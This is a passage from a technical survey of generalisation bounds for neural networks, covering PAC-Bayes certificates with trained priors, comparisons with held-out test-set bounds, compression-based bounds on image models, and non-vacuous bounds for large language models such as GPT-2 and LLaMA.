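1. Train the network in the ordinary way on 50% or 70% of the data, and use the weights as the mean of the prior. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, keeps the prior from overfitting.
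2. Start the posterior at the prior and train its means and standard deviations on all the data, with a PAC-Bayes bound as the objective.
3. Compute the certificate on the examples that the prior has not seen, by inverting the binary KL divergence.

The objective in the second step needs a smooth loss between 0 and 1, so they kept the probability of the correct class at or above 0.00001 and divided the log loss by its new maximum of 11.5. They compared the square-root form of the bound, the refined Pinsker formula and Thiemann's version, which has an adjustable parameter. The refined Pinsker formula gave the best certificates on MNIST, and the square-root form gave the best on CIFAR-10. Thiemann's version usually gave lower test errors but looser certificates.

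The table shows results for the refined Pinsker formula on MNIST, using a four-layer convolutional network, and for the square-root form on CIFAR-10, using one with 15 layers and about 13 million weights. The bounds hold with 96.5% confidence. The third column gives the test error of the network at the centre of the prior.

| Dataset | Prior | Test error, prior | Test error, Gibbs predictor | KL divergence per example | Certificate |
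|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | random initialisation | 94.78% | 5.13% | 0.1039 | 21.65% |
| MNIST | trained on 50% | 1.04% | 1.04% | 0.0001 | 1.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | trained on 50% | 16.88% | 16.86% | 0.0007 | 19.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | trained on 70% | 14.90% | 14.75% | 0.0003 | 16.67% |

With the untrained prior, the certificate is about four times the test error, much like Dziugaite and Roy's result. The trained prior makes the KL divergence per example about a thousand times smaller, and the certificate is then within about half a percentage point of the test error on MNIST and two points on CIFAR-10.

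The certificate of 16.67% may be slightly too low. For 15,000 examples, the training error of 15.48% and the KL divergence that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report would give a certificate of about 17.1%. The difference is small compared with the improvement over earlier bounds.

The third and fourth columns show that, in the last three rows, the Gibbs predictor is hardly better than the prior, so almost all the learning took place before the PAC-Bayes step. García-Pérez and colleagues conclude that on a task like CIFAR-10 the approach becomes equivalent to splitting the data into a training set and a test set, with the PAC-Bayes procedure added.

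Giving the KL divergence less weight in training lets the posterior move further from the prior, but the certificate still includes the full divergence. On MNIST with the untrained prior, this change lowered the test error from 5.1% to 3.1% and raised the certificate from 21.7% to 28.2%.

The certificates also helped to compare models. In more than 600 runs with different settings on a tenth of the MNIST training data, models with lower certificates tended to have lower test errors, so Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues chose their settings by the certificate and did not need a validation set.

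### Removing the rescaling freedom

Training the prior reduces the KL divergence by moving the prior closer to the posterior. More recent work removes a part of the divergence that is unrelated to what the network computes. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If we multiply all the weights leading into a unit by 10 and divide all the weights leading out of it by 10, the network therefore computes the same function, but the KL divergence can change a lot. For a unit with one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, and a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the distance term is 1 nat before the rescaling and about 50 nats after it.

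Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025) use this freedom to tighten the bound in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*. They rescale the posterior with a separate factor for each hidden unit and leave the prior unchanged. The rescaled posterior gives every function the same probability, so its training error and true risk do not change. Since a PAC-Bayes bound holds for all posteriors at once, we can search for the factors that give the lowest KL divergence without adding a penalty to the bound. For a zero-mean Gaussian prior, the problem is convex in the logarithms of the factors and has a single best solution. Updating one unit at a time with an explicit formula always reaches it.

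Rouchouse and colleagues tested the method on fully connected networks for MNIST, with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights, and on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with 5.2 million weights and a test accuracy of 86%. Rescaling typically cut the KL divergence to a quarter and halved the bound, and it made some vacuous bounds non-vacuous.

The bound was loose to begin with, however. On MNIST, the prior had a standard deviation of 1 and the posterior 0.03. This adds about 3 nats per weight to the KL divergence even if the means do not move. With 1.5 million weights, the total is about 4.5 million nats for 55,000 images, and even a quarter of that is far too much for a non-vacuous bound. The experiments did not include trained priors, which already make the KL divergence so small that rescaling could reduce it very little.

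Rescaling each unit by a fixed factor does not remove all the redundancy. The KL divergence between the distributions over functions is never larger than the one between the distributions over weights, and can be much smaller, so ideally we would use it in the bound. Rouchouse and colleagues prove that the bound remains valid for any representation of the weights that still determines the function. They study one made up of the products of the weights along each path through the network, together with the signs of the weights. Rescaling a unit does not change these products. But the products of Gaussian weights are not Gaussian, and paths that share a weight are not independent, so nobody has found a practical way to compute this KL divergence for a real network.

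## Does a PAC-Bayes bound beat a held-out test set?

In most published comparisons, testing a trained network on held-out labelled examples gives a tighter guarantee than a PAC-Bayes bound. The main exceptions involve small datasets.

### The test-set bound

Suppose a predictor f makes k mistakes on m examples that played no part in its training. If its true risk is p, the number of mistakes follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, defines the binomial tail inversion as the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with so few mistakes:

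B(m, k, δ) = max{ p : P[Binomial(m, p) ≤ k] ≥ δ }.

If a predictor f makes k errors on m test examples, the test-set bound R(f) ≤ B(m, k, δ) holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of those examples. It fails only if f makes so few errors that the probability of making that many or fewer was below δ.

Langford's example is a weather forecaster that always predicts "not rain" and is wrong on 38 of 100 days. A forecaster with a true risk of 45% would make 38 or fewer mistakes in about 10% of samples, and one with a true risk of 50% would do so in about 1%. The probability is 5% at a true risk of 46.7%, so 46.7% is the exact upper bound on the true risk for δ = 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality and the inverted binary KL divergence (the Chernoff version of the test-set bound) both give 50.2%, so only the exact calculation certifies that the forecaster is better than a coin toss.

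If a classifier makes no mistakes on m test examples, the test-set bound on its risk is 1 − δ^(1/m). For 500 test examples and δ = 0.05 this is 0.6%, about a tenth of the 6.2% that the PAC-Bayes bound with λ gave for zero errors on 500 examples.

The test-set bound also applies to a Gibbs predictor whose posterior does not depend on the test examples. We draw a fresh network for each test example and count the mistakes, so we don't need thousands of networks to estimate the posterior average. Langford calls the bound "essentially, perfectly tight", because for most true risks the share of samples on which it fails is close to δ. No method that uses only the number of mistakes can give a much tighter bound.

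### What a test set costs

The test examples cannot be used for training. Langford points out that for some learning problems, adding them to the training set would reduce the true risk from 0.5 to 0. For example, suppose the label indicates whether an unknown subset of 80 input bits contains an even number of ones. A learner that solves the corresponding linear equations almost certainly finds the rule from 100 random examples, but with 70 it can do little better than guess.

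A PAC-Bayes bound lets the posterior use every example, but the bound grows with the KL divergence. In the earlier test case (30,000 examples, 2% training error, a KL divergence of 100 nats and δ = 0.035), the PAC-Bayes bound was 3.4%. Suppose we instead hold out 3,000 examples, train on the other 27,000 and get a test error of 2.1%. The test-set bound is then 2.6%. It stays below 3.4% unless training on a tenth less data raises the test error above about 2.8%.

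### Fourteen comparisons

Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared the two approaches on 14 published results, eight from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues and six from a 2021 follow-up, *Learning PAC-Bayes priors for probabilistic neural networks*. In each case, researchers had trained a prior on part of the data and computed a PAC-Bayes certificate on the rest. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared this certificate with the test-set bound the researchers would have obtained if they had stopped after training the prior and used the remaining data as a test set. All bounds hold with 96.5% confidence, and the table gives error rates as percentages.

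| Dataset and network | Examples held back | Test error of the prior's network | Test-set bound | PAC-Bayes certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 1,840 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 14.0 |
| Bioresponse | 1,500 | 26.1 | 29.1 | 31.8 |
| Har | 4,119 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Electricity | 18,124 | 22.1 | 22.9 | 22.3 |
| Mammography | 4,473 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, follow-up | 30,000 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 30,000 | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.79 |
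| MNIST, convolutional | 30,000 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 1.55 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, 50% prior | 30,000 | 25.18 | 25.83 | 29.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, 70% prior | 18,000 | 21.69 | 22.49 | 23.77 |
| CIFAR-10, 13 layers, 50% prior | 30,000 | 19.14 | 19.73 | 21.27 |
| CIFAR-10, 13 layers, 70% prior | 18,000 | 15.78 | 16.49 | 17.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 50% prior | 30,000 | 16.88 | 17.44 | 19.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% prior | 18,000 | 14.90 | 15.60 | 16.67 |

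The test-set bound was tighter in 13 of the 14 cases, and the median difference over all 14 was about one percentage point. It also applies to a single fixed network instead of a randomised predictor.

These test-set bounds are estimates, because they combine the number of held-back examples with the network's error on the separate test images. The numbers of held-back CIFAR-10 images are also too high. The training set has 50,000 images, so training the prior on 70% of them leaves 15,000, not 18,000. With 15,000 images, the last test-set bound rises from 15.60% to 15.66%. But Picard-Weibel and colleagues used the Chernoff version, which is slightly loose, and the exact binomial calculation gives about 15.4%.

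Electricity is the exception. For a certificate of 22.3%, the Gibbs predictor must have erred on at most about 21% of the held-back examples, while the prior's network erred on 22.1% of the test examples. The posterior may have learned something from the held-back examples, or those examples may have been easier than the test examples. If they were easier, a real test-set bound would have been lower too. With an error of 21%, it would be about 21.8%, below the certificate.

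According to *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Dziugaite and colleagues acknowledged that bounds from a test set would be tighter than their PAC-Bayes bounds. García-Pérez and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks were still significantly weaker than estimates from a test set.

### Why the posterior adds so little

If the posterior equals the prior, inverting the binary KL divergence gives the Chernoff test-set bound with an extra term of log(2√n) nats. For 15,000 held-back images this term is 5.5 nats, compared with 3.4 for log(1/δ). At an error rate of 14.9%, it raises the bound from 15.7% to 16.2%. The KL divergence in the last row, about 4.5 nats, raises it to 16.5%. To make up for this, the posterior would have to be clearly more accurate than the prior.

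The posterior cannot easily move far from the prior, because the prior is narrow. Networks drawn from a wide prior would be noisy and have high error rates, so a tight certificate needs a small prior variance. Even small changes to the weights then add a lot to the KL divergence. In a network with 13 million weights, moving each weight by a tenth of a prior standard deviation adds 65,000 nats, more than four for every held-back image. A KL divergence of 4.5 nats means that the typical weight moved by less than a thousandth of a prior standard deviation.

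Results from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues weaken the argument that PAC-Bayes has the advantage of using all the data. They call a method self-certified if it uses all available data to produce both a predictor and a reasonably tight certificate. Their method fits this definition, but it learned very little from the images held back from training the prior. With 15 layers, the PAC-Bayes step barely changed the test error, whereas adding 10,000 of those images to the prior's ordinary training lowered the prior's test error from 16.88% to 14.90%.

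### Choosing among many models

A PAC-Bayes bound holds for all posteriors at once, whereas a test-set bound holds for a single predictor. If we test M networks on the same held-out examples and keep the best, the union bound adds log M nats to the test-set bound's log(1/δ) term.

For 15,000 examples, testing 245 networks adds 5.5 nats to the test-set bound's penalty, the same as the log(2√n) term that the PAC-Bayes bound always contains. If we also count the 4.5 nats of KL divergence, we could test about 22,000 networks before the Chernoff test-set bound had the same penalty as the PAC-Bayes certificate. But the list of networks has to be fixed in advance. If each result influences which network we train next, M must count every network that we might have tested. For gradient descent on the held-back examples, that number is enormous, so a bound that holds for all posteriors is useful there.

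Another possible advantage is using the certificate to choose settings without a validation set. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues did this successfully on a small part of MNIST, but a worse model can have a better certificate, as happened when they gave the KL divergence less weight in training. Langford warns that choosing the classifier with the lowest bound improves the worst-case guarantee but not necessarily the true error.

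### When data are scarce

PAC-Bayes should have its best chance of beating a held-out test set when there are few examples, because the test set uses up data that is badly needed for training. The evidence on whether it does is mixed.

Langford trained support vector machines on eight datasets with 145 to 1,428 examples. A PAC-Bayes bound computed on all the data was informative, but looser than a test-set bound computed on 30% of them. A different bound, which gave each classifier a share of δ that depended on the sequence of choices the learning algorithm had made, was tighter than a bound from a 20% test set on some of the smaller datasets.

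In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Andrew Foong, Wessel Bruinsma and two colleagues tested how tight PAC-Bayes and test-set bounds can be. They generated two-class classification problems with one input and only 30 or 60 examples each. For each bound, they trained a neural network on 80,000 such problems to turn a dataset into a predictor with the lowest possible bound. For PAC-Bayes, the network learned the prior and the posterior, and in one version also the convex function that measures the gap between training error and true risk. They then compared the average bounds on 1,024 new problems at 90% confidence, using between 0% and 80% of each dataset to learn the prior for PAC-Bayes or to train the predictor for the test-set bound.

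The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than any Chernoff test-set bound, but the exact binomial test-set bound was the tightest of all when it used 40% of the data for training and 60% for testing. With 30 examples, that split leaves 18 for testing. The exact calculation matters at this size because one mistake on those 18 gives a bound of 20% with the binomial distribution and 24% with the Chernoff version.

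With the same 40% split, however, the predictor with the best guarantee had roughly twice the true risk of the PAC-Bayes predictor, which had learned from all 30 examples. Someone who needs an accurate predictor might therefore prefer PAC-Bayes even though its guarantee is worse. Ordinary users also lack 80,000 similar problems from which to learn a prior, so their PAC-Bayes bounds would probably be looser.

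Foong and colleagues trace part of the difference to the proof technique. When the posterior equals the prior, the general PAC-Bayes theorem gives at best the Chernoff test-set bound, whatever convex function we choose. Finding a PAC-Bayes bound that reduces to the exact binomial test-set bound is an open problem.

*Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) reports the opposite result. When data was scarce, certificates for networks trained on the full dataset were significantly tighter than both the Chernoff and binomial test-set bounds. Part of the disagreement may come from the size of the test set, which Lamb and colleagues varied from 0.1% to 50% of the data in experiments with language models acting as judges.

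Their PAC-Bayes certificates, which used all the training data, were tighter than test-set bounds when the held-out fraction was small, by up to 27 percentage points on the Egida benchmark and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. Test-set bounds became tighter once about 10% of the data was held out on these two benchmarks, and 1% on a third, Aegis. On the fourth, BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within three percentage points of each other at every held-out fraction tested.

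A very small test set is easy to beat because it gives a loose bound. Even if a predictor makes no mistakes on ten test examples, the 95% confidence upper bound on its true risk is 26%. According to Picard-Weibel and colleagues, practitioners typically reserve 10% to 35% of their data for testing, and in that range the test set did about as well as PAC-Bayes or better on all four benchmarks. The advantage of PAC-Bayes is therefore clearest when even a tenth of the data is too much to set aside.

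PAC-Bayes also takes more computing time, both in training and in the sampling needed for the certificate, although *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* describes the extra time as manageable for small datasets.

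## How does compressing a network give a bound on its error?

To get a compression bound, we write the trained network as a string of bits and use the length of the string in place of the KL divergence. The bound covers a single network with fixed weights, so we don't have to average over random draws of the weights. We can also train on every example and compute the bound on the same examples, whereas a trained prior and a test set each use up some of them.

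### From code lengths to a prior

A code assigns each model it can represent its own string of bits, called a codeword. In a prefix-free code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a decoder can detect where each codeword in a stream of bits ends. If the bits come from fair coin tosses, the stream starts with the codeword of model f with probability 2^(−len(f)), where len(f) is the codeword's length in bits. The stream can start with at most one codeword, so these probabilities add up to at most 1.

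We can therefore turn them into a prior. Let Z be their sum and set P(f) = 2^(−len(f))/Z. If the posterior puts all its weight on one model f, then

KL(Q‖P) = log(1/P(f)) = len(f)·log 2 + log Z ≤ len(f)·log 2.

The KL divergence is at most the code length converted to nats, at 0.69 nats per bit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the unequal-shares bound from the first section then gives, for every model in the code at once,

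R(f) ≤ r(f) + √( (len(f)·log 2 + log(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Ordinary computer files do not form a prefix-free code, because one file can be the beginning of another. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) proves a version of the bound for any code that gives different models different files. It assigns each possible file length a share of the prior, with the shares adding up to 1, and divides each share equally among the files of that length. This adds only the logarithm of one over the share to the bound's complexity term. If files of len bits get a share of 1/(len·(len + 1)), the addition is about 2·log(len) nats, or 18 nats for a file of 10,000 bits.

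Any compressor gives a valid bound because the proof does not depend on how we found the file. We can look at the training data, discard most of the weights and round the rest. However, we have to fix the decoder before seeing the data, and r(f) has to be the training error of the decoded network. The guarantee covers that network and not the original one. The decoder can contain the network's architecture and the random numbers for its initial weights without adding to the code length.

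### The universal prior

Each code gives a different prior. The universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work, covers all codes at once. It sets P(f) = 2^(−K(f))/Z, where K(f), the Kolmogorov complexity of f, is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs f.

No algorithm can compute K(f) for every model, but the bound only needs an upper limit on it. Any program that outputs f has length at least K(f), so the size of an actual compressed file, plus the bits needed to mark where it ends, gives such a limit. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, used this prior and fixed the decompression method in advance so that its length did not count.

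In practice, this gives the same number as using the code itself as the prior. The universal prior helps when we want to choose between codes, because we then only have to add the bits that identify our choice. If we try eight file formats and report the shortest file, we add three bits.

### How many bits can a sample pay for?

The calculation is simplest for a network without training errors. A predictor with true risk R gets all n examples right with probability (1 − R)^n. Setting this equal to the predictor's share of δ gives

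R(f) ≤ 1 − 2^(−len(f)/n)·δ^(1/n).

The confidence parameter hardly matters here, since δ = 0.05 has the same effect as 4.3 extra bits. The bound therefore depends almost entirely on the number of bits per training example. The table shows how large the file can be for a given bound (1 KB is 1,024 bytes). CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ImageNet has about 1.28 million.

| Bound on the error rate | Bits per example | File size, 50,000 examples | File size, 1.28 million examples |
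|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0145 | 0.09 KB | 2.3 KB |
| 10% | 0.152 | 0.93 KB | 24 KB |
| 50% | 1 | 6.1 KB | 156 KB |
| 90% | 3.32 | 20.3 KB | 519 KB |

With ten classes, writing down one label takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. If the compressed network's file is as long as the list of training labels, the bound on its error is therefore 90%, which is the error rate of random guessing. Only a shorter file gives a useful bound.

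Random labels can almost never be compressed much. Lotfi and colleagues point out that there are so few short files that at most a fraction 2^(1−c) of all possible labellings can be shortened by c bits. A network that fits random labels must therefore be about as long as the labels, and its bound is vacuous, as it should be. The real CIFAR-10 labels have more structure and can be compressed. The best network that Lotfi and colleagues found, together with the bits needed to correct its predictions, took 8.6 KB, compared with 20.3 KB for the labels themselves.

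### The first bound at ImageNet scale

Zhou and colleagues trace the link between short descriptions and generalisation back to the 1980s. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp applied it to very small networks in 1993. By 2018, engineers had developed good methods for shrinking networks to run on phones, and Zhou and colleagues used these methods to compute bounds.

For MNIST, they took LeNet-5, a small image network with 431,000 weights, removed 98.5% of the weights and rounded the rest to 16 shared values per layer, which produced an 8.1 KB file. They then added a little Gaussian noise to the remaining weights, so that the posterior covered many similar networks, each with its own codeword. As in the second section's example with 1,000 equally good predictors, spreading the posterior lowers the KL divergence, here by 1.9 KB. This left an effective size of 6.2 KB and gave an error bound of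 46%. The effective size is 0.85 bits per training image, which alone gives a bound of about 45%.

The first non-vacuous bounds for ImageNet were for a MobileNet, an architecture designed to be small, with two thirds of its weights removed. The compressed file was 452 KB, or 350 KB after the adjustment for noise. The noisy network was wrong on 35% of the training images, and the pruned network was wrong on 40% of the validation images. At 95% confidence, the bound on the error was 96.5%, and the bound on the probability that the correct class is not among the network's five best guesses was 89%. Both bounds were below the error rates of random guessing, 99.9% and 99.5%, but far above the measured error.

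Zhou and colleagues calculated that if a network with a training error of 10% and a test error of 30% could be compressed to 30 KB, its bound would be sharp. Inverting the binary KL divergence gives a bound of about 32%.

### Training in a random subspace

The file for a pruned network has to record which weights are left, as well as their values. In LeNet-5, about 6,500 of the 431,000 weights remained. If their positions were random, recording them would take about 48,000 bits, nearly twice the 26,000 bits for their values. Lotfi and colleagues avoided having to record positions by training fewer numbers in the first place.

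They write the D weights of the network as

θ = θ₀ + P·w.

Here θ₀ is the random initialisation, w is a list of d numbers, and P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns. Gradient descent adjusts only w, so the weights can move only within a random d-dimensional subspace. The decoder regenerates θ₀ and P from a known random seed, so the file only has to contain w. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) introduced the technique and used the smallest d that still allows a good solution to measure a problem's difficulty. A dense matrix P is slow for large networks, so Lotfi and colleagues built it from two much smaller random matrices, which worked almost as well. The best bound for CIFAR-10 used d = 3,500.

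At 32 bits each, 3,500 coefficients take 112,000 bits, or 2.2 bits per image, so the error bound could be no lower than 79%. The next step, quantisation, therefore rounds each coefficient to one of a few shared values, here seven. Training then continues for another 30 passes through the data, adjusting both the coefficients and the seven values. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient calculation treats it as leaving each coefficient unchanged.

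Arithmetic coding then compresses the list by giving common values fewer bits. If H is the entropy of the values' frequencies in bits, the list takes at most d·H + 3 bits. With seven values, H is at most log₂ 7 = 2.81, so the coefficients take at most about 9,830 bits. The file also stores the seven values at 16 bits each and their frequencies at 12 bits each, which adds 196 bits and brings the total to about 10,000 bits, or 1.2 KB.

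Lotfi and colleagues also had to account for choosing the settings after seeing the results. Their full search covered four learning rates, 18 values of d, five numbers of levels and two ways of initialising the levels, which makes 720 combinations. A union bound over all of them adds log₂ 720 bits, or ten when rounded up, which is negligible next to the 10,000 bits for the network.

Finally, they computed the training error of the decoded network and put it into Catoni's bound, which gave 58.2%. Given this bound and the file size, the compressed network must have been wrong on about a third of the training images. The error is this high because they minimised the bound. At this error rate, one more training mistake raises the bound by the same amount as 1.6 additional bits, while one more coefficient takes up to 2.8 bits. A larger subspace therefore lowers the bound only if each additional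 coefficient corrects nearly two training images.

### Bounds with and without a data-dependent prior

The table compares the bounds, in percentages, at 95% confidence. In the fourth column, the starting point θ₀ is a network trained on a different dataset (SVHN house numbers for MNIST, and ImageNet for the two CIFAR datasets). In the last column, θ₀ is trained on part of the same dataset, and the bound uses only the remaining examples.

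| Dataset | Zhou and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues, random start | Start from another dataset | Start from part of the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 58.2 | 35.1 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 94.6 | 81.3 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 96.5 | 93.5 | – | 40.9 |

With a random start, the improvement on MNIST came from reducing the network from 6.2 KB to 0.4 KB. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a test error of about 1% next to both MNIST bounds. That figure is probably the error of an uncompressed LeNet-5, because the bound of 11.6% implies a training error of about 4% for the compressed one.

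On ImageNet, the compressed size fell from 350 KB to 46 KB, but the bound improved by only three percentage points, to 93.5% (the text of the 2022 paper gives 94.1%). By the same backward calculation, the smaller network must have misclassified roughly 70% of the training images, twice as many as the 2018 network.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, confirmed that the training error dominates these bounds by recomputing the bounds for different sample sizes on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The quantised network's training error was large and rose towards its test error as the sample grew, while the KL divergence stayed almost constant.

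Pretraining on ImageNet hardly shrank the compressed CIFAR-10 network (from 1.2 KB to 1.0 KB), but it lowered the implied training error from about a third to about 14%. Pretraining therefore helped mainly because a network of similar compressed size fit the training data better.

The bounds in the last column are much lower, but they involve no compression. The best subspace had dimension zero in every case, so the final network was the one trained on the first part of the data (50% for MNIST and ImageNet, 80% for the CIFAR datasets). Lotfi and colleagues point out that this makes the bound a variant of an ordinary test-set bound. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) identifies the ImageNet network as MobileViT. The penalty on the 640,000 remaining ImageNet images is only about half a percentage point, so the network's error on them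 must have been about 40%.

### Later results on images

Later bounds have mostly used a pretrained network and described only a small change to it. Bazinet and colleagues trained a network on part of the data, added a small set of new weights, called an adapter, and compressed only the adapter, to 0.03 or 0.04 KB. The bound was 2.45% on MNIST, where the test error was 0.89%, and 20.15% on CIFAR-10, where the test error was 14.95%. These bounds again use data-dependent priors, and on CIFAR-10 the adapter improved the pretrained network only marginally, if at all.

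The new part can also be text. CLIP is a model that matches images with descriptions, so one sentence per class turns it into a classifier. In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) searched for sentences with a low training error and used the language model LLaMA-7B as the prior. The KL divergence is then the negative logarithm of the probability that LLaMA gives the sentences, which is also their length under arithmetic coding. On CIFAR-10, the bound was 6.3% and the test error 2.8%. On ImageNet, handwritten sentences had a training error of 24.3%, a test error of 25.6% and a bound of 31.9%. The gap between the bound and the training error corresponds to only about 21 bits per class.

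These bounds assume that CLIP was not trained on the images used to compute them. Akinwande and colleagues note that this is difficult to verify because CLIP's training data are not public. The bounds also do not cover how CLIP learned its features. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) showed that the compression method works for language models too.

The lowest recent bounds for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 do not use compression. Göring and colleagues train additional networks on four fifths of the data and classify each held-out image by the labels of its nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer. They add up this classifier's error rate, its disagreement with the network, and the network's disagreement with one trained on all the data. For a ResNet-50 with a test error of 4.3%, the bound was 12.4%. The method requires unlabelled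 images that no network has trained on, and it is closer to a test-set bound than to PAC-Bayes. On ImageNet, a nearest-neighbour classifier using features from DINOv2, a pretrained image model, had an error rate of 20.9% and a bound of 23.1%. This bound is valid only if DINOv2 was not trained on the images used to compute the bound.

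## How tight are the bounds for large language models?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The usual measure of its quality is the average log loss per token, in bits. OpenAI's GPT-2 models have a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so guessing uniformly gives a log loss of 15.6 bits, and any bound above that is vacuous. For pretrained models that write good text, the lowest published bounds are between 4 and 8 bits, while a good model's loss on web text is about 3 bits. Bounds are much closer to measured performance when most of the model is frozen and training changes only a tiny part of it.

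### Three obstacles

The compression bound from the previous section requires a loss with a maximum, independent examples, and a compressed file that is short relative to the number of examples. Ordinary language-model training meets none of these conditions.

Prediction smoothing deals with the unbounded log loss in the way described in the fourth section, by mixing the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution, here over the V tokens of the vocabulary:

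p(token) = (1 − α)·p_model(token) + α/V.

No token now has a probability below α/V, so the loss lies in an interval of length Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α). For GPT-2 with α = 0.1, smoothing raises the loss by at most 0.15 bits per token, and Δ is 18.8 bits. With α = 0.01, the maximum increase falls to 0.014 bits, but Δ rises to 22.2 bits. The guarantee covers the smoothed model. We can choose α after training if we add the bits that describe the choice to the file length.

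The second obstacle is that the tokens in a document depend on each other. We can either count each document as a single example or use an inequality for martingales, which are sequences whose next change has mean zero given everything before it.

Finally, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) note in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* that modern language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. Suppose a corpus has ten million documents and Δ is 18.8 bits. To keep the penalty below one bit, the compressed model can take up at most about 10 KB. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million weights, so this allows one bit for every 1,500 weights. Keeping the penalty this low therefore requires either extreme compression or a way to count more examples.

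### Whole documents as examples

The first non-vacuous bounds appeared in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, a 2023 preprint by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, published at a conference in 2024. They treated each document as one example, used its average log loss per token as the loss, and compressed the model with a method they called SubLoRA.

SubLoRA combines the random subspace from the previous section with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 768-by-768 matrix, thin matrices of rank 4 have 6,144 entries in total, compared with about 590,000 in the full matrix. SubLoRA also confines these entries to a random subspace, so training adjusts only a short list of numbers. Lotfi and colleagues used SubLoRA to train the smallest GPT-2 architecture from scratch on OpenWebText, a collection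 of web pages with 9 billion tokens, then rounded and coded the trained numbers as in the previous section.

| Method | Bound on log loss (bits) | Bound on the error rate for the next token |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 96.4% |
| LoRA without the subspace | 13.09 | 100% |
| Subspace without LoRA | 14.59 | 96.5% |
| Ordinary training, then rounding and coding | 70.76 | 100% |
| Random guessing | 15.62 | 99.99% |

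Measuring the loss on only 10,000 random documents cut the computation from three days on eight GPUs to 45 minutes on one. At 95% confidence and with Δ = 18.8, the sampling adds about 0.2 bits to the bound.

A log loss of 12.12 bits is equivalent to choosing uniformly among about 4,450 tokens. The compressed model also wrote ungrammatical text that overused common tokens, so the guarantee covered a model that no one would want to use.

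In another experiment, Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, leaving only information about which tokens occur together. The bounds got worse, but the log-loss bound was still non-vacuous. A model can therefore have a non-vacuous bound at this level without having learned word order.

They also trained larger GPT-2 variants, with 354 to 849 million weights, and got bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits. They took this as evidence against the view that larger models are merely better at memorising. But the improvement over the smallest model is at most 0.17 bits, and the bounds on the error rate show no consistent trend with size.

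### Tokens as examples

If each token counts as an example, OpenWebText provides 9 billion of them. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, used Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality to martingales. The martingale here is the running total of the differences between each token's expected loss, given the preceding text, and its actual loss. With unequal shares of δ, as in the compression bound, the inequality yields, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all models at once,

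average expected loss ≤ average training loss + Δ·√( (log(1/P(f)) + log(1/δ)) / (2m) ),

where m is the number of tokens and P(f) is the prior weight of the model. If Δ varies from token to token, its root mean square takes its place.

The left-hand side of the bound is the model's loss when the next token is redrawn from the true distribution of continuations, averaged over all the contexts in the training data. For example, if a training document begins with "The weather in Lisbon today is sunny", we keep the first six words and draw the next token again. The bound does not cover contexts that are absent from the training data, so it does not bound the loss on new documents.

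This matters when the context almost determines the next token. A fresh draw then almost always returns the token from the training data, so a model that has memorised the text does as well as one that has learned the underlying rule. When many continuations are plausible, memorising the one in the training data is not enough for a low loss. Lotfi and colleagues sampled continuations from LLaMA2-7B, a Meta language model with 7 billion weights, as a stand-in for the true distribution. The continuations varied widely for many contexts, especially near the beginning of a text.

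They also estimated the quantity on the left-hand side for four GPT-2 models and found correlations of 97.9% with accuracy and 99.1% with perplexity on other language tasks. This is weak evidence because the four models differ mainly in size, and almost any measure that improves with size would correlate highly with their performance.

### Results for GPT-2 and LLaMA

With so many more examples, moderate compression is enough, and using the subspace makes the bounds worse. The LLaMA2 bounds use the Amber dataset, which has 1.2 trillion tokens, and models whose weights other researchers had already rounded to 2 bits each. All bounds in the table hold with 95% confidence.

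| Model | Compression | Bound on log loss (bits) | Bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | SubLoRA | 10.49 | 90.4% |
| GPT-2, 124 million | structured (Monarch) matrices | 7.65 | 75.9% |
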